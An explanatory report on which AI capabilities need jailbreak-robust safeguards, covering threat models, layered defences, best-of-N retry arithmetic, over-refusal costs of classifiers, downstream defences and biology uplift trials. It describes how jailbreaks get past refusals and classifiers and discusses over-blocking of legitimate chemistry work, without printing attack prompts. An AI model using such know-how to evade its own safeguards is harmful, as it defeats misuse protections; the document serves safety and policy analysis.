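# Which AI capabilities need safeguards that hold against determined attackers

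## Average-case refusal and worst-case robustness: what each means

AI developers train language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, to refuse requests for harmful help. Many of their valuable capabilities are dual use, meaning they can serve both legitimate and harmful purposes. A model that can find a flaw in a company's software for its engineers can also find it for a thief, and a model that can explain a laboratory procedure to a student can also explain it to someone who wants to spread a disease. Refusal is one of several safeguards, or measures against misuse, and the one most users have encountered.

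Refusal works well on people who ask plainly, but less well on persistent users, who can often find a jailbreak, a way of prompting the model that gets past its safeguards. A jailbreak that produces a rude limerick does little harm, but even one may be too many if it produces working help with a weapon that could kill thousands of people. Someone has to decide for which capabilities an occasional jailbreak is acceptable, and that decision depends on two standards of protection, average-case refusal and worst-case robustness.

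Average-case refusal means declining harmful requests as people ordinarily phrase them. A tester sends the model a set of typical harmful prompts and counts the refusals; a score of 99% means that the model answered one prompt in a hundred. Worst-case robustness means holding against the best attack that an attacker with specified skill, time and money can find. Typical prompts don't test this, because the attacker will look for unusual ones.

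*AI Risk Management Should Incorporate Both Safety and Security* (Qi, Huang et al., 2024) traces the split to two older disciplines. Safety engineers deal mostly with accidents, whose frequency they can estimate from past data. Security engineers deal with people who choose where to attack, so past frequencies help them little. If a failure occurs once in a million ordinary uses, an attacker can trigger it every time. Average-case work minimises the expected loss E[L(x)] over requests x from a fixed distribution, while worst-case work minimises the largest loss, max L(a), over attacks a in a set A.

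Critics of jailbreak research have pointed out that the answers people extract about topics such as bombs tend to be naive and impractical. Qi and colleagues reply that the guardrail is worth defending anyway, as practice for future models whose answers will be less naive. That is a fair argument for research into defences, but it gives developers little help in deciding which capabilities need robust protection now. Qi and colleagues also warn against dismissing refusal training because someone has broken it. Refusal training still reduces accidental and casual harm, and for many capabilities that may be enough.

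### Robust against whom?

The set A contains whatever the attacker is able to try, so "robust" has meaning only for a specified attacker. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, make this point about the attack success rate, the usual published score, which is the share of harmful goals that an attack achieves against a model. Readers can interpret this rate only alongside a threat model that specifies what counts as success, the set of harmful goals the tester sampled from, and the attacker's working conditions, including resources and information.

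Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, found that assessments made before a model's release routinely leave the assumed attacker implicit or describe the attacker inconsistently. Zhang proposes specifying six attributes in advance: technical skill, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Most attackers fit one of four rough types.

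Curious users try a few odd prompts for amusement and don't plan to hurt anyone. Qi and colleagues put them in a grey area between ordinary use and attack. These users give up early, and average-case refusal stops most of them.

The persistent novice has a harmful purpose, patience and no expertise. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (2025), a worked model of how a developer might argue that its protections suffice, defines this person as having little or no experience in the relevant field and less than $30,000 to spend. It counts something as a misuse attempt only if the novice works on it for more than two weeks. A developer could defend different figures, but these give testers a definite standard to use.

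Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, distinguishes people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, from a "well-resourced team". Its example of such a team is a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhD graduates of leading universities. The policy's most demanding tier adds users backed by top-tier states. A state can also try to steal the model's weights, the numerical parameters needed to run it. If it succeeds, it can run the model without any outside safeguards.

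In a July 2026 draft for grading jailbreaks, Anthropic separates an attacker's expertise in the harmful field from their expertise in manipulating language models. A capable virologist may be very bad at jailbreaking, and someone who is good at it may be unable to tell a working protocol from nonsense. The draft also scores how easily an attacker can obtain a technique. Novices can use a jailbreak once someone posts it publicly, so a test that limits them to jailbreaks they devise themselves will overstate the safeguard's robustness.

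### The layers of protection

Developers combine several safeguards, an approach that security engineers call defence in depth.

- Refusal training changes the model itself, so that it declines harmful requests.
- Classifiers are separate automated systems that read requests and answers and block the dangerous ones.
- Access controls reserve sensitive capabilities for users whom the developer has vetted.
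- Monitoring looks through past conversations for signs of misuse, so that the developer can ban accounts and repair weaknesses.
- Weight security keeps thieves from copying the model.

Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) groups these measures into security for the weights, changes to the model, and protections in the system around it. The 2026 International AI Safety Report, as Zhang summarises it, adds societal resilience, which means limiting the damage after every technical layer has failed. Makers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, can no longer rely on most of these measures once they release a model.

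*Securing AI Through Defense in Depth*, from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), calculates how much protection layered safeguards could provide. If each of five layers stops 90% of attacks and the layers fail independently, an attack gets through all five with probability 0.1^5, or 0.001%. But if all five layers miss the same 10% of attacks, the combined system also misses 10%, and four of the layers add no protection. Real systems lie somewhere between those figures, and a developer can find out where only by attacking all the layers together.

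### Narrow and universal jailbreaks

A narrow jailbreak unlocks one behaviour and little else, while a universal jailbreak is a single technique that unlocks a wide range of harmful answers within a domain. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), the launch announcement for two versions of one powerful model, defines a universal jailbreak more strictly, as anything that lets a user use the model as if it had no safeguards.

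The difference between narrow and universal jailbreaks matters most for harms that take many steps. If a project needs help with twenty separate problems, an attacker who has only narrow jailbreaks must find a new one for each problem, which takes time and gives the developer twenty chances to notice. An attacker with a universal jailbreak can reuse it for all twenty. The difference matters very little for a harm that needs only one short answer, because a narrow jailbreak that unlocks that answer is as good as a universal one.

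### The arithmetic of repeated attempts

A high refusal rate sounds like strong protection until one counts tries. Let q be the chance that a single try succeeds. The try fails with probability 1-q, and if the tries are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1-q)^k. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1-(1-q)^k.

A model that refuses 99% of the time has q = 0.01. An attacker who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once, and one who tries 500 times has a chance above 99%.

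| Refusal rate per try | 10 tries | 100 tries | 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 9.6% | 63.4% | 99.3% |
| 99.9% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 39.4% |
| 99.99% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 4.9% |

To limit an attacker who tries 100 times to a 1% chance of success, the model has to refuse about 99.99% of the time. If the worry is that anyone at all succeeds, k is the total number of tries by all attackers. A thousand people trying five times each against that 99.99% model have a 39% chance that at least one gets through.

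Chouldechova and colleagues re-examined a published comparison in which one attack method had a success rate of 89% and its rival 31%. The first method got 392 tries at each request, while the second got one. A method with a 1% chance of success per try has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 tries, so the comparison was weak evidence of which method was better.

Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, put 50 harmful requests to Llama 2-7B, a small, old open-weight model, in their original wording. With one answer per request, the stricter of their automated evaluators found no harmful answers. With 100 answers per request, it found at least one for half of the requests. A cruder evaluator that only looked for refusal phrases counted all 50 as successful attacks, though some of the answers were incoherent or off topic. Taking the worst of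 100 answers also magnifies an evaluator's errors, so the true figure may be lower than half. The model was tested without a classifier.

Real tries are not independent, and the dependence between them can affect the result in different directions. For this reason, *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of how researchers evaluate models, treats the simple formula as a hypothetical. Near-copies of a failed prompt tend to fail too, so 100 of them may amount to only a handful of independent tries.

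Models also resist some requests better than others. Suppose two models both refuse 99% of the time. The first has a 1% chance of complying with any request on any try, so the formula fits it exactly. The second always complies with one request in a hundred and never with the rest. After 500 tries at a randomly chosen request, an attacker has a 99% chance of success against the first model and still only 1% against the second. With a spread between those extremes (a Beta distribution with parameters 0.1 and 9.9), the chance is about 22% after 100 tries and 33% after 500. For a given average refusal rate, uneven resistance can only lower the attacker's chance on a randomly chosen request. But attackers don't choose at random, and one who would accept any of several routes to the same harm will drift toward the requests the model resists least.

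Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, turned this into a forecasting method. They fit a Beta distribution to the success chances of different requests. Under that model, the share of requests still unbroken after N tries shrinks roughly in proportion to N^(-α), far more slowly than the exponential decline in the simple formula. α is small when many requests are close to unbreakable. From 100 tries per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.66 points, against 12.04 for a simpler baseline. One attack method did worse than another on the first try but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A single-try score can therefore rank two attacks, or two defences, in the wrong order.

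People who learn from each refusal have the opposite effect, because their attempts improve and q rises. Once they find a universal jailbreak, q comes close to 1 for every later request. The developer can also respond: if monitoring catches the attempts and the developer closes the account after the twentieth, the attacker can't make a hundredth from that account. The 63% is therefore not a forecast for any particular product, but it shows why even a very high refusal rate on typical prompts cannot replace a test against a determined attacker.

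### What stronger blocking costs

No developer claims complete resistance to jailbreaks. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access*, issued in June 2026 during a dispute over a reported jailbreak of Claude Fable 5, Anthropic said it suspects that "perfect jailbreak resistance is not currently possible for any model provider". Anthropic had an obvious interest in saying so that week, but it had admitted much the same at the model's launch, before the dispute, and outside evidence agrees. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in its *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 that it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested, though the expert time needed was rising for some. Anthropic says it aims to keep jailbreaks either narrow or very expensive to produce, and to use monitoring to catch those that work.

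A developer can make a safeguard more resistant to attack by blocking more requests, but this produces more false positives, which are harmless requests that the safeguard blocks. Many requests are ambiguous, so a classifier needs a line between what it allows and what it blocks. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes a "safety margin," in which the company sets that line well within the range of harmless requests, so that the model answers only those that look clearly safe. A jailbreak that gets just past the line then usually obtains something harmless. A wider margin lets fewer dangerous requests through, but more ordinary users find the model unhelpful.

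Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that an earlier classifier system wrongly flagged 1.5% of questions from a general chemistry exam and 26% of questions from an expert-level one, so such a system obstructs working chemists most. The problem is worse when few users intend harm. If ten people in a million have harmful intentions and a classifier wrongly stops 1% of the others, it turns away about ten thousand innocent people to catch at most ten.

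Better classifiers reduce the trade-off. *Constitutional Classifiers* found that larger classifiers generally made fewer such mistakes at the same level of robustness. Fable 5 launched with safeguards that passed most biology and chemistry requests to a weaker model. Two months later, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced an update that cut the biology-related handovers by about 85% in the company's testing. But for any given classifier, a stricter setting interferes more with legitimate use.

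A developer that applied its strictest setting to every subject would routinely turn away chemists, nurses and network administrators, and somebody would still find a jailbreak. Developers should therefore reserve robustness for the capabilities where one success by a plausible attacker would do enough damage to justify making the model less useful to everyone else.

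## Questions that decide whether a harm needs robust safeguards

A developer can sort most capabilities by asking five questions about each harm that they might enable:

1. How bad is one success?
2. Does the harm grow with the number of successes, or can a single success cause most of it?
3. How much uplift does the model give, and to whom? (Uplift means how much more likely, faster or better someone completes a task with the model than without it.)
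4. Can the attacker get the same help elsewhere?
5. Can later defences stop, detect or repair the harm?

Asking the questions in this order saves work because an early answer can make the later ones unnecessary. If one success does little damage and the damage adds up slowly, average-case refusal is usually enough, and there is no need for an expensive uplift study. If the model adds nothing to what attackers already have, even a perfect safeguard won't prevent the harm. Safeguards need worst-case robustness when the harm is severe, the model makes it materially easier, and later defences can't contain it.

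### Severity and accumulation

A developer should judge severity by a plausible bad case, because the typical case may be a failed attempt that hurts nobody. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) takes a benchmark from recent California and New York laws, which treat a risk as catastrophic if it could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

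Harms of similar total size can build up in different ways. Losses from scams rise with the number of victims, so halving successful scams roughly halves the losses. A contagious pathogen spreads on its own, so the first release may do nearly all the damage, and preventing a second achieves much less. Cyberattacks can follow either pattern. A ransomware gang may extort one company at a time, but a worm spreads from network to network without further effort from its author.

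### Uplift for a particular attacker

Whether an AI's answer makes a harm feasible depends on what the person asking already has. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026), from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, explains this in terms of ladders and gates. A gate is the point at which a specified harm becomes feasible for a specified actor. The ladder is whatever the actor can use to reach it, such as expertise, money, materials and staff. Every actor already has some rungs, and AI can add others by supplying information, writing code or working out why an experiment failed. The height of a gate represents how hard the harm is to bring about, not how bad it would be.

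How much a model helps someone build a nuclear weapon depends on what they already have. An ordinary person who learns about uranium enrichment from a model still has no centrifuges or uranium. A state with reactors, engineers and a civilian nuclear industry may lack only some specialised knowledge, so the same explanation could bring it much closer to a weapon. CSIS therefore wants evaluators to name the harmful outcome, the actor and the resources that actor already has. It also wants them to identify which bottleneck the model eases and the resulting change in speed, scale, reliability, concealment or required expertise. They should then record which human and physical obstacles remain, and whether the same capability helps defenders.

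Describing the path to a harm as a series of steps is more useful for finding missing steps than for comparing risks, because it treats an actor as either reaching a step or not. Help from a model usually raises the chance of success gradually.

Uplift to novices deserves particular attention because ability and motive seldom go together. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026) that people who could build a biological weapon tend to have long training, promising careers and a lot to lose, and that very few of them want to kill at random. A model that gave their ability to anyone who asked would also give it to people who have the motive.

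Uplift also depends on what else the attacker could use. In 2021 two researchers took a drug-discovery model that normally avoided toxic molecules and made it seek them out. After a few hours on a 2015 laptop, they had a list of more than 40,000 toxins, some predicted to be more lethal than the nerve agent VX. They had built the model from public data and software, so a safeguard on one company's product would not have stopped a skilled person from doing the same. Anderljung and Hazell recount this case in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (2023) and still favour restricting such models, because fewer people could then cause harm. Their argument holds for people who can't build such a model themselves, but it weakens once someone else publishes one.

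### Expected harm

A simple formula combines the answers:

expected harm = attempts × share that get past safeguards × added chance of success × damage.

*Attempts* is the number of projects each year in which someone asks the model for help causing the harm. One attempt may involve hundreds of prompts. For rare harms, this is the hardest term to estimate because so few people have tried. Amodei concedes that many violent people may lack the patience for a project lasting months, or may not want to use disease as a weapon. He considers this flimsy protection, since the motive has to arise only once.

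*The share that get past safeguards* is the fraction of attempts in which the attacker gets the help they need, after as many tries as they want. Refusal training and classifiers mainly affect this term.

*The added chance of success* is an attacker's chance of succeeding with the model's help minus their chance with the best alternative. If an attacker would succeed 3% of the time with the model and 2% of the time without it, the model adds one percentage point, and refusing to help lowers the attacker's chance by only that much. If someone would never have tried without the model, their baseline is zero, so their whole chance of success counts as added.

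*Damage* is the average harm from one success, after later defences have done what they can.

Anterola and colleagues use a similar formula. For each route to a harm, they multiply the number of attempts by the chance of success and the damage, then subtract the same product for a world without AI. Their fuller version lets AI change all three terms, which matters when a model makes an expert's attack more destructive but no more likely to succeed. They also multiply the result by a factor for how the developer releases the model. Public access through the developer's own service counts as 1, and restricted access counts as less than 1. Open weights can count as more than 1, because users can copy the model, retrain it and remove its safeguards.

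Precise answers are unlikely. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) modelled nine kinds of cyberattack, estimating the number of attackers separately from the number of attempts each one makes. They estimated that the AI of the time raised the risk in seven of the nine, and no single term explained the increase. The cybersecurity experts they consulted disagreed far more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities, and Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on their exact numbers. For biological weapons, Anterola and colleagues found the evidence too limited to support any numerical estimate. The formula is still useful for finding which term affects the answer most and for checking whether a decision would still hold if the estimates were badly wrong.

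### Two invented cases

Every number in this example is invented. In the first case, scammers use a model for mass phishing, sending messages that trick people into handing over money or passwords. Each message counts as an attempt. In the second case, people with little training seek help to make and release a pandemic agent.

| | Mass phishing | Pandemic agent |
|---|---|---|
| Attempts per year | 10 million | 100 |
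| Added chance of success | 1% | 0.1% |
| Damage per success | $500 | $10 trillion |
| Expected yearly harm, nothing blocked | $50 million | $1 trillion |
| Expected yearly harm, 99% of attempts blocked | $500,000 | $10 billion |

Blocking 99% of phishing attempts removes $49.5 million of the harm. The remaining 1% amounts to about 1,000 thefts of $500 each, which banks and police can handle as they handle other fraud. Improving the safeguard further would prevent at most another $500,000 in losses a year.

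Blocking the same 99% of attempts in the pandemic case leaves $10 billion a year in expected harm, 20,000 times as much as in the phishing case. The developer would have to block 99.995% of attempts to bring the expected harm down to that of phishing with no safeguard. Even if the figures for the number of attempts and the added chance of success are both ten times too high, blocking 99% still leaves $100 million a year, 200 times as much as for phishing with the same safeguard.

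Phishing losses also arrive steadily, so the developer can measure them and adjust. The $10 billion from pandemics is an average over many years with no damage and a rare year with $10 trillion of it. With 99% of attempts blocked, the chance of a pandemic in any one year is about 0.1%. With nothing blocked it is about 10%, and even then there is a 37% chance that ten years pass without one, so years without a pandemic are weak evidence that the safeguard works.

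### When attackers retry

So far the 99% has referred to whole attempts. If the model instead refuses 99% of individual tries, and each attacker makes 100 independent tries, 63% of attackers succeed at least once. Expected harm in the pandemic case rises from $10 billion to about $630 billion, so refusals prevent just over a third of the harm expected without them.

The harm from phishing also rises, from $500,000 to about $32 million, but it can't exceed the $50 million that scammers would cause with no safeguard. Making the phishing safeguard robust would save about $31 million a year, which the developer would have to weigh against obstructing honest marketing emails and appointment reminders. Scammers also may not bother to retry, because each message is worth an average of $5 to them, which hardly justifies a hundred tries unless software makes them.

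A project that needs help with many steps takes an attacker more tries. Suppose an attacker needs all of twenty separate answers, and each try has a 1% chance of getting the answer sought. With 100 tries per answer, the chance of getting any given answer is 63.4%, but the chance of getting all twenty is 0.634^20, or about 0.01%. With 500 tries per answer, the chance of getting all twenty rises to 88%. A persistent attacker is therefore still likely to succeed, but it takes up to 10,000 tries unless they have a universal jailbreak.

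### When restricting a capability is worth the cost

A restriction can prevent a great deal of harm but sacrifice even more benefit from legitimate use. Anderljung and Hazell, writing for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, call this problem the Misuse-Use Tradeoff and assess it with two ratios. The Value Ratio is the total harm from misuse divided by the total benefit from legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio is how strongly the restriction affects misuse divided by how strongly it affects legitimate use. (The paper's verbal definition inverts this ratio, but its formula is correct.) Multiplying the two ratios gives the harm prevented per unit of benefit lost, so a restriction is worthwhile when the result is above 1.

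A hypothetical filter that stops 90% of misuse and 1% of legitimate use has a Targetedness Ratio of 90. If a capability's benefits are 1,000 times its harms, multiplying 90 by the harm-to-benefit ratio gives 0.09, which means the filter destroys about eleven times as much value as it saves. If benefits and harms are equal, the product is 90, and the filter saves 90 times as much value as it destroys. The same filter could therefore be foolish for email but an obvious choice for a narrow technique in virology.

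Anderljung and Hazell also divide misuse into stages, which they call the Misuse Chain: someone acquires a capability, the misuse does harm, and society responds. They generally prefer to intervene after the first stage, because by then it is clearer how someone has used the model's answers.

Anderljung and Hazell, in *Preventing Harms From AI Misuse*, a summary of the paper, give three conditions that strengthen the case for restricting the capability itself:

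- The harm from misuse is especially large.
- Measures at the later stages work poorly without the restriction.
- The developer can restrict the capability without obstructing much legitimate use.

Tools for designing toxins are good candidates for robust safeguards. Chemical attacks can cause severe harm in very many places, and punishment comes too late for the victims. A developer could block highly toxic compounds by default and approve access for researchers who need them. Spear phishing, which uses messages tailored to one victim, is a poor candidate because the messages look like ordinary correspondence. Anderljung and Hazell suggest logging suspicious requests for it and investigating users who keep making them.

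These conditions determine whether to restrict a capability at all. How hard the restriction must be to break depends on how long attackers will persist and how much damage a single attacker could do.

### The case for defending downstream

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor think developers mostly put their defenses in the wrong place. In *AI safety is not a model property* (AI Snake Oil, 2024), they argue that whether an answer is dangerous usually depends on circumstances the model has no access to. For example, a phishing email may only mention a deadline and ask an employee to open an attachment. The attachment is the malicious part, and the attacker never shows it to the model, so a model could reliably refuse to write phishing emails only if it refused to write ordinary emails too.

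Narayanan and Kapoor extend the argument to biological weapons. Most of an attacker's questions would concern ordinary laboratory work, so a model that could never help an attacker would have to refuse all bioengineering questions. Disinformation is just as hard for a model to prevent, because propagandists can ask for an accurate summary of a news story and add the misleading context themselves. Attackers in these examples don't need a jailbreak, so even perfect resistance to jailbreaks wouldn't stop them. Narayanan and Kapoor want most defences placed downstream, where attackers use what the model produced. For phishing, that means email scanners and lists of malicious websites.

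They allow a few exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. They first included intimate images made without the subject's consent, then withdrew the example because a model can't detect whether the subject consented. But they still think it reasonable for developers to block all nude images, since this burdens legitimate users much less than blocking all emails would.

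That concession limits the argument, because a developer doesn't need to know a user's intentions if few people have an innocent reason to ask. Hardly anyone needs advice on making a pathogen spread more easily, so the developer can vet the few who do and refuse everyone else. The argument is strongest for requests that look like everyday work, and much weaker for the few steps specific to a weapon. *AI safety is sometimes a model property*, a published reply, similarly holds that some protections belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket rules for either are unhelpful.

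In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan favour resilience, which they define as the capacity to withstand and adapt to harm. When worms began to spread across the internet, people kept using computers and improved browsers, operating systems and patching. Automated tools for finding software flaws have long outperformed unaided people. Anyone could download them, but defenders gained a great deal because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge that such transitions are painful, that schools, hospitals and power grids are at real risk from AI-assisted attacks, and that attackers can adopt a new tool faster than large organisations can. They think restrictions on access may give society a few months, which it should use to strengthen its defences.

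They mainly argue against government control over which models companies may release. A company could accept their whole argument and still put a strong classifier on its own model.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) restated the case in November in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which also announced a new research organisation. They expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They want a broad range of defences, with making models behave well as only one part, and write that resilience, "the most neglected component today, must become central". If they are right about availability, someone will eventually have the dangerous capability without the safeguards, and downstream defences will have to limit the harm.

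### Harms that leave later defences no time

Some harms can spread faster than people can respond. Amodei points out that a pathogen spreads by itself, while detection, vaccination and treatment require people to organise quickly on a huge scale. Unless they are exceptionally fast, much of the damage will happen before they can stop it. He expects prevention to remain the main protection against biological attack until technology shifts the balance towards defence. He is more hopeful about cyberattacks, where investment might let defenders keep up. Amodei runs a company that sells access to models with such safeguards, but the argument about speed doesn't depend on trusting him.

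Defences against a biological attack have to work faster than an epidemic spreads only if they begin after the release. The attack takes weeks or months to prepare, and during that time the attacker needs materials, equipment and usually synthetic DNA. Kapoor and Narayanan want stronger checks at these points, which are weak at present. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, and US law doesn't require suppliers to screen orders.

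The terms in the formula multiply, so a developer can compare these checks directly with a better safeguard. In the invented pandemic case, blocking 99% of attempts left $10 billion of expected harm. If screening stopped nine in ten of the projects that would otherwise succeed, that would fall to $1 billion, as it would if the developer raised the blocked share from 99% to 99.9%. Screening would also stop people who used another company's model or none at all. However, a developer can improve its own classifier this year even though it can't make 38 suppliers screen their orders.

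In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner agrees that a single attack could be catastrophic, but thinks that trying to restrict a dangerous capability forever would be oppressive and futile, because the cost of reproducing it keeps falling. She wants governments and companies to use the period before it becomes widely available, which she calls an "adaptation buffer", to build defences such as DNA screening, disease monitoring and vaccine capacity. She admits that this period may prove too short. A developer deciding how robust its safeguards must be should count only the defences that already work.

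## Measuring how much models help with biological and chemical weapons

The formula for expected harm includes the added chance of success, which researchers can measure with an uplift trial. They recruit people who resemble the attacker they have in mind and randomly assign them to two groups. One group can use AI models and the internet, while the control group can use only the internet. Both groups attempt a harmless task that requires much the same skills as a dangerous one. Graders, who ideally don't know which participants had a model, score the results. The difference between the groups' scores is the uplift.

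The control group is essential because a model's correct answer adds nothing if the person could have found it with a search engine. Researchers can count correct answers to test questions, mistakes in a written plan, or successful experiments. This choice matters just as much as the control group, because a model that greatly improves people's test scores may do little to help their experiments succeed.

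Researchers also have to decide whether to leave the model's safeguards on. A trial with safeguards on measures how much the public product helps its users, including the effect of refusals, while a trial with them off measures how much an attacker would gain from a jailbreak that removed every safeguard. Trials with safeguards off are more useful for deciding how robust a safeguard must be, because the developer needs to know how much a bypass would help an attacker.

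The first controlled trials found that models gave little help. In 2024 the research organisation RAND compared 15 teams planning a biological attack, some with a model and some without. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026; CBRN stands for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear) reports that the plans did not differ significantly in viability. Also in 2024, OpenAI tested GPT-4 with 50 PhD biologists and 50 students and found small gains that could have been due to chance. Both studies tested models from 2023, so they are now mainly of historical interest.

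### A trial in a working laboratory

In the summer of 2025 the non-profit Active Site ran the largest public trial to date in a physical laboratory, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). Active Site recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. It assigned 77 to a group that could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, with safety classifiers off, and 76 to a group that had only the internet. Everyone received four hours of training in using language models and could use the laboratory during 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

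Participants attempted five tasks that together stand in for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Three of the tasks formed the core series. The researchers set goals but gave no instructions, and participants had to work out which supplies they needed. They could read online forums but couldn't ask anyone for help.

Four people with models completed the core sequence (5.2%), as did five people without them (6.6%). With so few successes, the true ratio between the groups' success rates could plausibly lie anywhere from 0.24 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% with models and 19% without. They calculate that, at the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result makes a very large effect unlikely, but the trial could easily have missed a moderate one.

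The team also combined all five tasks in one statistical model and estimated a 1.4-fold increase in success on a typical task, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The estimated probability that AI models helped at all was about 86%. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than a planned analysis would.

Participants with models also got further. For 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked, a larger share of the model group than of the control group reached that step. In the cell culture task, 69% of the model group succeeded, compared with 55% of the control group, and they did so about six days sooner. A real attacker could keep working after the trial's eight weeks, so partial progress may matter more in a real attack than it did in the trial.

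The way participants used the models suggests that they didn't get all the help the models could give. They sent about 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded a photograph, even though that is an obvious way to show a model what has gone wrong with an experiment. Heavier users did no better than light ones. People with and without models both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over the weeks, people with models came to find them less useful, while people without them became more convinced that they were missing out.

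Active Site supplied the laboratory, equipment and materials, so the trial left out acquisition. This could bias the result in either direction. Models might help an attacker plan and buy what they need, but those steps also give suppliers and police a chance to stop the project.

An earlier pilot gives a weak hint in the same direction as the partial progress. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience to carry out a common procedure over three days. On the first attempt, three of the five people with ChatGPT o1 succeeded, against one of the five without it. After a second attempt, the totals were four with ChatGPT and three without. If ChatGPT made no difference, a first-attempt gap at least that large in its favour would still occur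 about a quarter of the time, and staff also helped anyone who got stuck. During preparation for the study, an earlier version of ChatGPT kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none.

### Tests on a computer

The effect looks far larger when people work on a computer. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026), a study for the data company Scale AI and the biosecurity group SecureBio, used eight sets of difficult biology problems. Ten participants from fields such as English and philosophy answered written questions over two months, sometimes with models and sometimes without. Another 47, who had science backgrounds and could program, each typically completed one longer design or coding task.

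Zhang and colleagues report that novices' accuracy rose from about 5% without models to just over 17% with them, or roughly three and a half times. They describe novices with models as 4.16 times as accurate (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), but that figure is a ratio of odds. Novices with models beat experts on three of the four problem sets with expert scores, though the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question. On a test of practical virology knowledge, novices scored 28% with models and 5% without, and experts scored 22%.

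Zhang and colleagues left the models' safeguards on. The body of the paper reports that 89.6% of participants with models gave *no indication* of difficulty obtaining dual-use information. The abstract describes them as having had little difficulty, but the team used automated tools to classify what participants wrote, so someone who met a refusal and didn't mention it would count as having had no trouble. The problems were also scientific questions, with no stated intention to hurt anyone. The figure is good evidence that the safeguards of mid-2025 seldom got in the way of dual-use biology, but much weaker evidence about whether they would have stopped someone who asked openly for a weapon.

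### Why the two results differ

Both studies used models from around the middle of 2025, so better AI can't explain the gap. Much of it arises because a novice can get the mark on a computer test by copying the model's answer, but can't do laboratory work that way. Models working alone often outscored novices who had their help, and participants who deferred to the models more tended to do better. The test therefore partly measured how faithfully people passed on the models' answers. Laboratory work takes manual skill and the ability to see when something looks wrong, which people may learn better from a video than from text.

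Novices also struggle to recognise bad advice. In the Active Site trial, models often gave wrong answers about the DNA assembly task. Participants with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the control group, but were no more likely to request the correct ones. An expert might have noticed the mistakes.

When a project requires a sequence of tasks, the tasks a model doesn't help with also limit how much it can raise the overall chance of success. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a project has three stages and a novice has a 60% chance of passing the first, 50% the second and 10% the third. The chance of passing all three is 3%. If a model made success certain in the first two stages but didn't help with the third, the overall chance would rise to 10%. The novice would be more than three times as likely to succeed but would still have a 90% chance of failing.

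The example also shows why ratios such as 4.16 and 1.4 can mislead, since the formula for expected harm uses a difference in the chance of success, which a ratio doesn't show. The measured difference was slightly negative for the core sequence in the Active Site trial and about 12 percentage points for Zhang and colleagues' problems. But answering a biology question correctly is far from building a weapon, so those 12 points don't belong in the formula either.

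Relying on either study alone could mislead a developer. Benchmarks exaggerate what untrained people can do with a model, while a trial with inexperienced users may understate what a patient, skilled user could do. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

### What forecasters expected

Before the Active Site results came out, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Parry, Williams and colleagues report in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* that the median predictions were 27% success with models and 12% without. Virologists were furthest off, at 40% and 30%. Superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, came closest, at 16% and 8%. Most forecasters overestimated how well the novices would do, with or without models.

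The result changed opinions about risk only a little. Among the 65 people who answered a second survey, the median estimate of the chance of a major human-caused outbreak in 2028 fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The definition included laboratory accidents and required at least 100,000 deaths or $1 trillion in damage. Their median estimate would rise to 0.7% if a repeat of the trial found 25% success with models and 5% without. They didn't expect that soon, and their median prediction for the model group's success rate was 7% in a 2026 repeat and 11% in 2030.

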